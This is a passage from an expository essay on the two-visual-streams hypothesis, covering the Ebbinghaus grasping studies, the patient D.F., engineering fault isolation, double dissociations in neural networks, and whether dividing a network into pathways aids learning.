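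Kopiske and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered replication with 144 people, 36 in each of four laboratories, and varied the size of the circles separately from their distance. Under the obstacle account, the grip should have been wider with large circles close to the disc than with small circles far from it. It was narrower with the large, close circles (68.0 mm) than with the small, distant ones (68.5 mm). In the traditional displays, the grip averaged 69.1 mm with small circles and 68.0 mm with large ones, so grip size changed in the direction of the illusion.

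Whether the illusion affected grasping as strongly as perception depends on how one measures perception. When people showed a disc's width with finger and thumb without seeing their hand, each extra millimetre of disc added 1.60 mm to their estimate, but only 0.92 mm to their grip when they grasped the disc. To correct for this, Kopiske and colleagues divided each illusion effect by the corresponding slope. For grasping, the difference of 1.15 mm in the traditional displays becomes 1.15 / 0.92 = 1.25 mm, or about 4% of a 30 mm disc. The corrected effects on grasping and perception were similar.

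Some defenders of the two-stream model distrust the correction. Without it, the illusion affected manual estimates significantly more than grasps. But the uncorrected manual estimates also mostly differed from the results of a visual matching task, even though the model counts both as perception. In a further test that did not need the correction, the researchers chose pairs of discs that looked roughly equal in size in their surroundings but differed by 1.15 mm on average. People's grips did not differ significantly between the two discs.

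This is strong evidence that the Ebbinghaus illusion affects grasping. It is weaker evidence against two streams, since an illusion that arose before they divide would affect both. Results also differ between illusions. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) used one that changed perceptual judgements by about 10% but had no effect on grasping. They treat grasping as moving each digit to a position on the object, and suggest that the Ebbinghaus illusion affects the hand because it distorts perceived positions as well as size. If so, the difference between illusions can be explained without separate systems for perception and action.

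Henke (2024), in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, defends part of the original conclusion. He cites various cases in which action resists an illusion, including the hollow mask and a target that seems to shift when the frame around it is off-centre. People misjudge that target's position but point to it fairly accurately. Henke argues that such results strongly support separate representations for perception and action but only moderately support separate systems, because one system could produce both representations.

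Researchers even dispute whether the two streams use separate representations. In *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception*, Christiansen, Christensen and colleagues (2014) showed people a faint bar for 47 milliseconds. Participants reached to place a finger and thumb on its ends, then reported its length and orientation with a keyboard. In two groups of seven people, the two responses agreed far more often than chance would predict. The researchers took this as a sign of a common representation. But the bar was barely visible, so errors that arose in V1 could have affected both responses in the same way, even if the streams worked separately after that.

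### Proposals for more than two pathways

In 2021 Pitcher and Ungerleider proposed a third pathway, on the outer side of the brain, for perceiving the movements of other people. *From Multimodal Sensorimotor Integration to Semantic Networks* (Michon and Aboitiz, 2025) describes it as running from V1 through the motion area MT to the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. This pathway handles moving faces and bodies, while the ventral stream handles objects and still faces. The proposal makes MT, which the two-stream account places in the dorsal stream, part of the third pathway.

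Part of the evidence, according to *Multimodal processing in face-to-face interactions*, is that areas along the proposed pathway respond to movement on both sides of the visual field, whereas the ventral stream favours the side opposite each hemisphere. A July 2025 commentary, *Face (e)motion and the third visual pathway*, discusses further support from recordings by Yan and colleagues, in which activity in MT and the superior temporal sulcus differed in timing from activity in both dorsal and ventral areas. The commentary adds that no direct fibres are known to link the sulcus with the fusiform gyrus, a ventral area involved in recognising faces, though signals may pass between them through the inferior temporal cortex.

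Researchers already use the proposal to interpret new data. *Pregistered movie-fMRI analyses reveal altered visual feature encoding in autism in pSTS*, from March 2026, reports that complex visual features accounted for less of the activity in the back of this sulcus in autistic participants. The study examined a region on the proposed route but did not test whether the route is separate from the other two.

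Other proposals subdivide the streams. MacNeil and Enns describe Rizzolatti and Matelli's division of the dorsal stream into an upper channel through the superior parietal lobule and a lower one through the inferior parietal lobe, each leading to a different premotor area. *Scanpath EEG dynamic, a new perspective for neuroaesthetic connoisseurship in paintings* outlines a scheme with three branches, one each for guiding actions, spatial working memory and navigation. Michon and Aboitiz mention a proposal to split the ventral stream into one branch for recognising objects and another for actions.

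These schemes do not all use the same criteria, so their branches cannot simply be added up. Still, like D.F.'s pointing errors, they weaken any inference from a deficit to the dorsal stream as a whole.

### The defenders' reply

Milner objects that critics often attack a model he and Goodale never proposed. In 1995 they wrote that "neither the ventral nor the dorsal stream should work in isolation", and much of their work on D.F. examined what happens when the dorsal stream loses ventral input. He adds that the senses influence one another in the brain, but nobody concludes from this that they form a single system.

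Milner describes the model's claims correctly, but allowing the streams to exchange information also makes the model harder to refute. Whenever D.F. fails at an action, a defender can say that the action needed help from the ventral stream. That explanation is more convincing if the model predicted the failure beforehand. By Milner's own account, the model predicted her trouble with delays and with judging weight. It did not predict her trouble with the T-shaped hole or the dorsal stream's contributions to depth perception.

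The first premise therefore holds only with qualification. The streams are distinct pathways with different outputs, and each is relatively specialised, as D.F.'s simple grasps and the magnetic stimulation results show. But they are not modules, because they exchange information at several stages and many ordinary tasks depend on that exchange. An engineer who wanted to copy the arrangement faithfully would have to include these links.

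## When a pattern of failures identifies the faulty part

Because the two streams exchange information, one failed test rarely shows which stream is damaged. A combination of passed and failed tests can locate the damage more reliably. Engineers who maintain engines and batteries face a similar problem and have worked out when a set of test results can identify a single faulty part. Their reasoning doesn't depend on what the parts are made of, so it applies both to patients and to programs that answer questions about photographs.

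### Detecting a fault and isolating it

Fault detection means noticing that something has gone wrong, and fault isolation means identifying the part responsible. Engineers often do both with residuals, signals that stay near zero in a healthy system and move away from zero when certain faults occur. For example, a residual might be the difference between a battery's measured temperature and the temperature a model predicts from the battery's current.

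A residual compares two ways of obtaining the same quantity, so it requires redundancy. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) therefore identifies the part of a system's model that has more equations than unknowns, where measurements can contradict each other. Engineers can detect a fault if it appears in an equation in that part. They can isolate fault X from fault Y if X still appears in that part after they remove the equation containing Y, which means that some test reacts to X but not to Y. X can be isolable from Y even when Y is not isolable from X.

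### A fault table for two pathways

Imagine a program with an identity pathway, W, which works out what an object is, and a location pathway, L, which works out where it is. A combining stage, J, puts their results together. An engineer gives the program three tests:

- Name the object: the photograph contains one object, and the program has to say what it is.
- Point to it: the photograph is the same, but the program only has to give the object's position.
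- Point to the named object: the photograph contains several objects, and the program has to find, say, the kettle.

The last test depends on W, L and J. If a faulty part always makes the program fail every test that depends on it, the results are as follows.

| Faulty part | Name the object | Point to it | Point to the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | fail | pass | fail |
| L | pass | fail | fail |
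| J | pass | pass | fail |

Each row is the signature of one fault. The engineer isolates a fault by finding the signature that matches the observed results, as *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) describes. The engineer can detect a fault if its row contains at least one failure, and can tell two faults apart if their rows differ, as all three do here. The last test alone would detect every fault but couldn't show which one had occurred.

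Now suppose that L also feeds W, perhaps by selecting the part of the photograph that W has to identify. A fault in L then makes the program fail all three tests, just as faults in both pathways would. An engineer who knew about the link and knew that only one part was broken could still identify L as the faulty part, because no other single fault causes all three failures. But if two parts might be broken, the engineer could not tell whether W was working, because every test that depends on W now also depends on L. The pointing test can still check L, since it doesn't depend on W.

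If W also feeds L, a fault in either pathway makes the program fail all three tests, and the engineer cannot tell which pathway is faulty. Repeating the tests does not help, so the engineer needs a different one, such as identifying a single large object photographed on a plain background, which W might do without L. D.F.'s simple grasps were a test of this kind, because they needed little from her ventral stream.

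Simultaneous faults make diagnosis harder even when the pathways are separate. A program with faults in both W and J gives fail, pass, fail, as if only W were broken, so the last test will still fail after an engineer repairs W. Faults in W and L together give three failures, which match no single fault in the original table. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) therefore allows engineers to use the signature of a combined fault only where it differs from the signature of every single fault.

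Engineers can isolate any number of simultaneous faults if each test reacts to only one fault, a property called strong isolability. To achieve this here, they would have to test J alone by giving it a correct name and a correct position and checking whether it combines them. This is easy when the parts exchange results through a defined interface, but a neurologist cannot give a patient's parietal lobe a corrected signal from the temporal lobe.

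A theorem in *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) extends the idea from pass/fail results to continuous outputs. If a fault's effect on the outputs overlaps with the effects it must be distinguished from, no fixed linear combination of those outputs can perfectly isolate it in the system's current state. It may be possible to isolate the same fault in another state, which is another reason to vary the test conditions instead of measuring the same thing more precisely.

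Faults in real systems are harder to tell apart than the systems' tables suggest. *A Realistic Simulation Testbed of A Turbocharged Spark-Ignited Engine System* (2020) reports two pairs of engine faults that cannot be distinguished using the model's structure alone. It describes even this result as a best case, because the analysis ignores fault size, sensor noise and model error.

### When tests are unreliable

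Probabilities can account for some of this uncertainty. Suppose that exactly one pathway is faulty, and that it is equally likely to be W or L. A faulty pathway makes its own test (naming for W, pointing for L) fail with probability 0.9 and makes the other test fail with probability *c*. Given which pathway is faulty, the two test outcomes are independent. *c* measures how much each test depends on the other pathway, so it rises with cross-talk.

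The program fails to name an object but points to it correctly. If W is at fault, the probability of this result is 0.9 × (1 − *c*). If L is at fault, the naming test must have failed through cross-talk, which has probability *c*, and the pointing test must have passed despite the fault, which has probability 0.1. The probability of the result is then 0.1*c*. Since W and L were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

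P(W is at fault) = 0.9(1 − *c*) / [0.9(1 − *c*) + 0.1*c*]

For *c* = 0.1 this is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The next table gives the same calculation for higher values of *c*. Its last column is the probability that the program fails exactly one of the two tests.

| *c* | Probability of the result if W is at fault | Probability of the result if L is at fault | Probability that W is at fault | Probability of failing exactly one test |
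|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

A clean dissociation identifies the right pathway with 90% confidence even when a fault in one pathway ruins the other's test half the time. But clean dissociations become rarer as cross-talk increases. At *c* = 0.8, the program fails both tests 72% of the time, and a double failure is equally likely whichever pathway is broken. Someone who blames the pathway whose test failed, and guesses at random when the tests agree, would be right 90% of the time at *c* = 0.1 but only 55% of the time at *c* = 0.8.

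Bullinaria notes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the best-known patients in neurology are the ones with the clearest dissociations. A reader who knows only those patients will overestimate how often a deficit reveals the site of the damage.

The calculation also assumes that L and W break down equally often. If L broke down nine times as often as W, the 0.90 at *c* = 0.5 would fall to 0.50. If the test outcomes are independent, a second photograph with the same result would raise the 0.69 at *c* = 0.8 to about 0.84, but at *c* = 0.9 no number of photographs would help. Independence is doubtful, however, because a blurred photograph can make the program fail both tests whatever is wrong with it.

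### When two parts share the blame

Engineers can avoid some of this guesswork with a component fix, replacing one part's output with a corrected one to see whether the whole system succeeds. Researchers have tried this on an image-captioning system. In the imaginary program, an engineer could give J the correct position of the kettle in place of L's answer. If the program then points to the kettle, L was at fault in that photograph, or at least correcting L was enough to fix the failure.

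Correcting one part is often not enough. Suppose correcting W raises the program's accuracy at pointing to named objects by 2 percentage points, correcting L raises it by 3, and correcting both raises it by 30. Someone who tried only one fix at a time would conclude that neither pathway mattered much and might look for the fault in J instead.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is one way to divide the 30 points. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be fixed. If the engineer fixes W first, W adds 2 points and L adds the other 28. If the engineer fixes L first, L adds 3 and W adds 27. The averages are:

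- W: (2 + 27) / 2 = 14.5 points
- L: (28 + 3) / 2 = 15.5 points

The shares add up to 30, but they do not show that W alone accounts for 14.5 points of failure. The Shapley values would be the same if correcting W alone gained 14.5 points and correcting L alone gained 15.5, and either fix would then be worth making by itself. In the original example, 25 of the 30 points appear only when the engineer makes both fixes, so the fault does not lie in either part alone. An engineer who reports Shapley values therefore also needs to report the gain from each separate fix.

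### The locality assumption

An engineer with a wiring diagram can draw up a fault table, listing the symptoms each broken part would cause, and then use it to find a fault. Neuropsychologists have also had to use patients' deficits to infer what the parts are. D.F.'s deficits helped to inspire the 1992 account of the two visual streams, which researchers then used to explain those same deficits.

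Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, pointed out that such inferences assume the undamaged parts of the brain go on working as they did before the injury. She called this the locality assumption. It would hold if the parts were modules in Fodor's sense, because damage to one part would not affect another that never used its information. Farah argued that the assumption is probably false in general. In the fault table, the link from L to W is enough to make it false.

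One of Farah's three examples was the selective loss of knowledge about living things. Farah and McClelland list two patients with this problem. JBR identified 6% of pictures of living things and 90% of pictures of nonliving things, and SBY identified 0% and 75%. Farah and McClelland built a network that divided its knowledge into what things look like and what they do or are for. It had no separate place for knowledge of living things, although such a place in the brain would be an obvious explanation for the patients' loss.

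Damage to the visual units mainly impaired the network's knowledge of living things, while damage to the functional units mainly impaired its knowledge of nonliving things. Visual damage also impaired knowledge of the functions of living things, because the intact functional units had relied on support from the visual ones. Someone who assumed that a loss of functional knowledge meant damage to the functional units would have looked for the fault in the wrong units.

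Another example was prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces. Some people with it cannot say whose face they are looking at but show signs of recognition on indirect tests. Researchers had taken this to mean that the face system was intact but cut off from the systems needed for consciousness. *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (1993) proposes instead that the face system itself is damaged, and that a damaged network's remaining knowledge shows up on just these indirect tests. The two explanations fit the same deficit but place the fault in different parts of the brain. Farah's remaining example was difficulty disengaging visual attention.

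One critical reply, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), argues that many neuropsychologists had already given up the assumption, and that doing so did not commit them to networks in which many units share each piece of knowledge. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) questioned how Farah's models violated it. Plaut's 1994 reply was titled *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*.

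D.F.'s difficulty grasping objects after a delay supports Farah's argument that damage to one part of the brain can change how undamaged parts work. If the difficulty came from missing ventral input, as Goodale and Milner think, then a surviving part of her dorsal stream had stopped performing one of its usual functions.

### Double dissociation in a single network

Many neuropsychologists inferred from a double dissociation that each task had a separate module. David Plaut challenged this inference in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), using a network that he and Tim Shallice had developed to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree".

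Bullinaria describes two patients with opposite reading deficits. PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract words, while CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words. The standard inference would be that the brain has separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

*Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes a network that learned 40 words. It took in a word's letters through 32 units, converted them into a pattern over 98 units that represented features of meaning, and then produced a pronunciation through 61 more. A small set of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and moved a rough pattern closer to the correct one. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words.

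Plaut removed connections in two places. Damage between the letter units and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections serving the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words, which had richer patterns, relied more on the clean-up units, and abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters. The two sets of connections therefore did different work, but neither was a module for concrete or abstract words.

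Bullinaria regards this as mostly a disagreement over the word "module", because the two places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. This reasonably supports inferring some difference between two damaged sites, but it does not justify the usual names for them. For example, an engineer who labelled the clean-up units "concrete words" would misunderstand what they did.

Diagnosis is also difficult because, according to Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, damage to either place in Plaut's network could sometimes produce either deficit. They tested a simpler network, with no hidden layer, on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random from one of two places.

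Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. A greater deficit for abstract words would therefore have been fairly good evidence of damage to the first set of connections, but a greater deficit for concrete words could have come from damage to either set.

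Some of the reversals may be due mostly to chance. Malharin and colleagues counted a double dissociation if some copies did worse on concrete words and others on abstract words, however small the difference. With 100 randomly damaged copies, a few are likely to show the less common pattern by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this point about another single-route network, whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. A neurologist who picks out striking patients from a large group also risks mistaking chance variation for a double dissociation.

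Bullinaria raises a related concern about small networks, in which a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself. Adding units spreads the processing more evenly, and he and Nick Chater found that the double dissociations then disappeared, leaving only single ones. Words that follow the usual pronunciation rules, such as "tint", survived damage better than exceptions, such as "pint".

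But Bullinaria also describes an exception. If the network sees some irregular words much more often than regular ones, damage spread across the whole network can produce a strong double dissociation. The irregular words are protected by their frequency and the regular words by their regularity, so which group suffers more depends partly on the kind of damage. Weaker double dissociations can arise when two tasks use the same resource in different ways. One task may suffer more from light damage and the other from heavy damage, so two patients can show opposite patterns because one is more severely injured.

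Recovery can also change the pattern of failures. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and found only a small difference in performance between kinds of word. After they retrained it, the difference grew into a strong dissociation. A patient tested years after an injury, as D.F. often was, may therefore show a pattern that comes partly from relearning. An engineer can avoid this problem by testing a damaged artificial network before retraining it.

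Double dissociations can still be useful evidence. Chater concludes that they don't reliably reveal the structure of the mind in general, and that researchers should weigh each case on its merits alongside other evidence. The probability calculation supports the same advice, since the same two test results can justify 99% confidence or none at all, depending on *c*.

### Ablating a microprocessor

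Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip whose design is completely understood. The chip ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Their simulation reproduced its 3,510 main transistors and could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

For the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still reached its first picture. According to their counts, which add up to one more than the number of transistors:

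- 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game.
- 1,560 stopped all three games.
- 200 stopped two games.
- 186 stopped only one game.

The 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. A game needs a particular transistor only if it uses that transistor's operation while starting up. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors", and Jonas and Kording therefore called the apparent finding "grossly misleading".

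Other methods also gave misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct part in setting it. Moraresku and colleagues used Granger causality to estimate the direction of influence between the visual streams. On the chip, this method correctly showed that the registers affected the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall.

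Jonas and Kording cautioned that a chip differs from a brain in many ways, and that brains can reorganise after damage. They also attributed part of the result to the tests, since every game uses many operations at once. They thought the lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran. They allowed that damaging a larger piece, such as the whole graphics chip, might separate broad functions, but they did not count that as understanding.

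The experiment is more useful for finding a fault than it looks. Three games that each pass or fail give at most 2³ = 8 patterns of results, too few to tell 3,510 transistors apart. That would take at least 12 such tests, since 11 give at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns. But if only one game failed, the search would narrow to at most 186 of the 1,946 transistors that can cause any failure. This inference is sound if exactly one transistor is stuck on, regardless of how its function is described.

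*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a similar case as a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer, picks out those with display problems and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She has learned very little about how a computer works, but she has correctly identified a part that the display needs.

Semiconductor engineers use this kind of reasoning to diagnose chips. Their software simulates faults, such as a connection stuck high or low, and compares the predicted failures with the ones seen when the chip is tested. Because the engineers know the chip's design, they can calculate which failures each fault would cause instead of guessing from broken chips. The software still produces only a list of possible locations, and the engineers may have to examine the chip physically to find the right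 one.

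## Whether dividing the work helps a network

Someone building a new network can choose whether to divide it, so it matters why the brain has two streams. If two streams make it easier to learn to see, an engineer has a reason to copy them. If they exist to keep nerve fibres short, software may gain nothing from them. Researchers have investigated this by training artificial networks with one or two pathways and comparing how well they learn or how closely their responses match a brain's.

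### The first simulations

The belief that separate pathways are efficient is as old as the two-stream theory, and *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) traces it to a 1977 paper by Gross and Mishkin. *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn, 1989) tested it with small networks. Each network's input was one of nine shapes at one of nine positions on a simulated retina, and its output had to identify both the shape and the position. In some networks, every hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) connected to all the output units. In others, one group of hidden units connected only to the shape outputs and the rest only to the position outputs.

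The split networks did better only when both groups had enough units, in which case splitting led to more efficient internal representations. Splitting a fixed number of units leaves fewer for each task, and the network does worse on a task that has too few. Ungerleider and Haxby later mentioned models of this kind as a sign that separate pathways may have computational advantages, but this is true only if each pathway has enough units.

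Rueckl and colleagues decided in advance which units would do which job. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto published work in which they wanted a network to learn the division by itself. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, by Jacobs and Jordan, describes a later version of the method, tested on the same shapes and positions. Three "expert" networks, with 36, 18 and 0 hidden units, received the image and a signal showing whether the current task was "what" or "where". A separate gating network received only the task signal and gave each expert *i* a weight *gᵢ*. The weights added up to 1, and the system's output was the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

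The experts competed for training examples. After each example, expert *i* corrected its own error in proportion to

*hᵢ* = *gᵢ* exp(−*eᵢ* / 2*σᵢ*²) / Σⱼ *gⱼ* exp(−*eⱼ* / 2*σⱼ*²)

where *eᵢ* is its squared error and *σᵢ* is a scaling constant. For example, if two experts have equal weights, *σ* = 1 and squared errors of 1 and 3, the better one gets 73% of the correction and the worse one 27%. The gating network also shifts its weights towards the better expert, so a small early lead tends to grow.

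Although one expert could have learned both tasks, an expert with hidden units always learned the shapes and the expert without any always learned the positions. This division was efficient, because a network without hidden units can work out the positions in these images. However, the gating network received a signal identifying the task, so it did not have to discover that there were two. The method also worked outside vision. When Jacobs and Jordan used it to control a simulated robot arm, different experts handled light, medium and heavy loads, and the system learned faster than a single network.

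Han and Sereno later repeated the comparison of one pathway with two in modern convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. According to *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, each object in their pictures consisted of a T-shirt, a pair of trousers and a shoe, and appeared at one of nine positions. *A spatial map* (2024) reports that networks with two pathways identify and locate objects more accurately than networks with one, but that separating identity from location creates a difficulty called the binding problem. If a picture contains a kettle and a toaster, one pathway can produce both names and the other both positions, with nothing to show which name goes with which position.

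### How two tasks interfere

The usual explanation for why splitting helps is task interference, in which two tasks push the same weights in different directions. During training, a network computes a gradient, which shows how quickly its error would rise if each weight increased. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose that naming objects and locating them share two weights. The gradient of the naming error is (3, 1) and the gradient of the location error is (−2, 1). If the network trained only on naming, a step of size *η* would reduce the naming error by about (3² + 1²)*η* = 10*η*. If it trained only on location, the location error would fall by (2² + 1²)*η* = 5*η*. When it trains on both, it follows the sum of the gradients, (1, 2), and the errors fall by:

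- Naming: (3 × 1 + 1 × 2)*η* = 5*η*
- Location: (−2 × 1 + 1 × 2)*η* = 0

Naming now improves at half its former speed, and location doesn't improve at all. Giving each task its own two weights would remove the conflict, but the network would need four weights instead of two and would lose any benefit that training on one task has for the other. If the location gradient were (2, 1), the sum would be (5, 2), and training on both tasks would reduce the naming error by 17*η* and the location error by 12*η*, more than training on either task alone would.

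Whether to share weights therefore depends on how similar the tasks are, and the answer may differ between layers. An early layer that detects edges is useful for both naming and locating objects. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* describes a way to measure how much each unit contributes to each task. The researchers applied it to one network that had learned two related tasks and another that had learned two unrelated ones from the same images. The related tasks shared many features in every layer, while the unrelated tasks shared progressively fewer in the later layers. This fits the interference account, but it does not show that separating the later layers into pathways would have improved either network.

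### Two streams from two goals

If interference explains why the brain has separate streams, two network branches trained for different goals should come to resemble them. *A Dual-Stream Neural Network* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model, built from two similar convolutional networks. WhereCNN received a wide, coarse view of a picture and learned to predict where people look. WhatCNN received a narrow view with more detail at the centre and learned to recognise objects. WhereCNN selected a point, and both branches took their next views from it. The model repeated this for eight points, avoiding places it had already visited.

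The researchers compared the model with brain scans of 11 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. For each small volume of brain tissue, they used 81% of the data to fit a weighted sum of one branch's activity to the scan. They then measured the correlation *r* between prediction and scan on the remaining 19%. To compare the branches, they calculated

*p*(where) = *r*²(where) / [*r*²(where) + *r*²(what)]

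so correlations of 0.2 for WhereCNN and 0.1 for WhatCNN would give 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. Values above 0.5 mean that WhereCNN predicted better. It generally did so in dorsal areas, and WhatCNN generally did so in ventral ones.

The two branches differed in both view and goal, and either difference might have produced this result. Choi and colleagues therefore trained two more branches, one that used the narrow view to learn where people look and one that used the wide view to learn to recognise objects. Pairs that differed only in view did not reproduce the split between the streams. Pairs that differed only in goal did better, and the original pair, which differed in both, did best.

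This is good evidence that goals matter more than views in this model, but much weaker evidence about how the brain's streams arose, because the researchers built two branches and chose a goal for each. Each branch predicted its own stream better than a single network with the same basic layers did. However, ResNet18 and ResNet34, which are deeper networks with one pathway, did about as well as the branches, so the model doesn't show that a good match to the brain requires two pathways.

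In *From Tasks to Topology* (2025), researchers trained one convolutional network, with no built-in branches, to classify three-dimensional objects and predict how to grasp them. The network developed two groups of features, one for perception (ventral-like) and one for action (dorsal-like), with a lot of communication between them. Using Shapley values to divide the credit for each task among the features, the researchers found that features became more selective in deeper layers. They also compared the network with electrical recordings from people's scalps. Ventral-like features matched the early and late parts of the brain's response, and both groups matched the middle part.

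Together with the work on unrelated tasks, this suggests that two different tasks can be enough to produce specialisation. It also weakens the case for building two pathways, since a network can specialise without them. But an undivided network has no built-in boundary between its specialised features, so an engineer who wanted to test the "dorsal" part would first have to work out which features belonged to it.

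### Two streams from one goal

A similar division has also emerged in a network trained with only one goal. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) gave a network two parallel pathways and trained both with the same self-supervised objective, so the network learned by making predictions about its own input rather than from labels supplied by people. The model matched recordings from the visual cortex of mice better than other models did, and it reproduced properties of both streams.

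Slides from a 2022 talk on this work at the Banff International Research Station (BIRS) compare the two-pathway network with a one-pathway version. Ventral-like and dorsal-like representations competed during learning, and the second pathway reduced this competition. Representations can therefore interfere with each other even when a network has only one objective, if that objective requires different kinds of information. Training with labels instead of self-supervised learning did not produce dorsal-like representations. The talk ended with the suggestion that parallel pathways and self-supervised learning might be a good strategy for AI systems that control something, which is narrower than recommending them for all vision.

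Finzi, Margalit and colleagues (2023), in *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, did without both the separate goals and the separate pathways. They trained a self-supervised network while encouraging units that lay near one another to respond similarly. The objective has the form

total loss = task loss + *α* × spatial loss

where the spatial loss is high when neighbouring units respond differently, and *α* sets how much this counts. The network predicted responses in a very large set of human brain scans and reproduced the division into streams. Models that the researchers trained on behaviours specific to each stream fitted the scans poorly.

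An earlier version of the work, *Topographic DCNNs trained on a single self-supervised task* (2022), explains why the spatial loss might matter. Neighbouring units with related functions need fewer long connections, so the loss serves as a proxy for the brain's need to limit wiring. Networks matched the brain best when this loss was weighted appropriately against the task, and when the task was self-supervised.

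These results appear to contradict those of Choi and colleagues, who found that different goals were the main reason their two branches matched different streams. However, Choi and colleagues varied the branches' views and goals without testing a network with one self-supervised goal and a wiring constraint. Finzi and colleagues compared such a network with models trained for particular behaviours, so their experiment more directly tests whether the streams need separate goals. Their conclusion still depends on having chosen suitable behaviours, because a poor choice of task for the dorsal stream would make the separate-goals account look worse than it is.

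Which explanation is right matters for engineering because the two imply different designs. Interference between goals can affect any network that learns several tasks. The need to limit wiring is mostly biological, since the distance between two units on a diagram doesn't change the resources an ordinary program needs to connect them. If the need to limit wiring alone produced the streams, copying them into software would solve a problem that software does not have.

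### A continuous organisation

*Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* (2025) questions the assumption, shared by all these models, that there are distinct streams to explain. The researchers used many neural networks to predict hours of human brain and behavioural recordings, and looked for the kinds of training that accounted for the predictions. They identified two computations, recognising objects and recognising motion regardless of what the moving thing looks like. Both emerged from the single goal of understanding how the world changes over time, but the features were spread continuously across the cortex and did not fall into separate streams.

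Another study of brain scans supports the idea of distinct streams. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the responses into components that can only be added together. The researchers did not have to specify in advance what the components represented or where they were. They found components for faces, scenes, bodies, food and words in the ventral stream. The lateral stream, on the outer side of the brain, had components for hand actions, motion and spaces within reach, among other things, and the dorsal stream had components for scenes and groups of people interacting.

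Even these lists overlap, since components for scenes appeared in all three streams and components for groups of people appeared in both the lateral and dorsal ones. Participants also saw still pictures, which are a poor test of areas that deal with movement and action. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because a gradual change across the cortex can still produce different responses at its two ends.

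It is hard to decide between these accounts of how the streams arose using brain scans, because networks with different designs can predict the same brain responses. Engineers don't need to settle this question, because they can build networks with and without the division and compare their performance.

### Separating the late layers

The fairest comparison of this kind comes from Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026), in *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*. They trained two convolutional networks to categorise objects and predict where a hand should grasp them. One network had a single pathway, while the other had shared early layers and then split into two pathways. Both had the same capacity, so size could not explain any advantage of the split network. The training set contained about 150,000 images, rendered from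 250 viewpoints using about 450 three-dimensional objects in 15 categories.

The tests used three kinds of unfamiliar image, showing new viewpoints, new objects from familiar categories, and new categories. On all three, the split network needed significantly fewer passes through the training data to reach a given standard of grasping. It also learned to categorise as fast as a network trained only for that, and its final accuracy was as high.

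The researchers also trained a network only to grasp, which allows a comparison with complete separation. After the networks had reached the required standard, both networks that had learned two tasks improved more than the grasp-only network at grasping from new viewpoints and at grasping new objects, so learning to categorise had helped them to grasp. On new categories, only the split network kept this advantage.

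Mirebrahimi and colleagues then examined the gradients of the two tasks and concluded that the split reduced interference in the late layers, while the shared early layers continued to benefit both tasks. In the two-weight example, the gradients would mostly agree early in the network and conflict later. The finding also explains how *From Tasks to Topology* can be right that an undivided network specialises by itself. Such a network can still learn both tasks, but it may take longer and generalise less well to new kinds of object.

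The study supports one division of the work for one pair of tasks. Grasping an object requires information about its exact shape and orientation, while categorising it requires ignoring many of those details, so the two tasks are especially likely to conflict. Dividing the network might help less, or worsen performance, when the tasks have more in common.

### Exchange between the pathways

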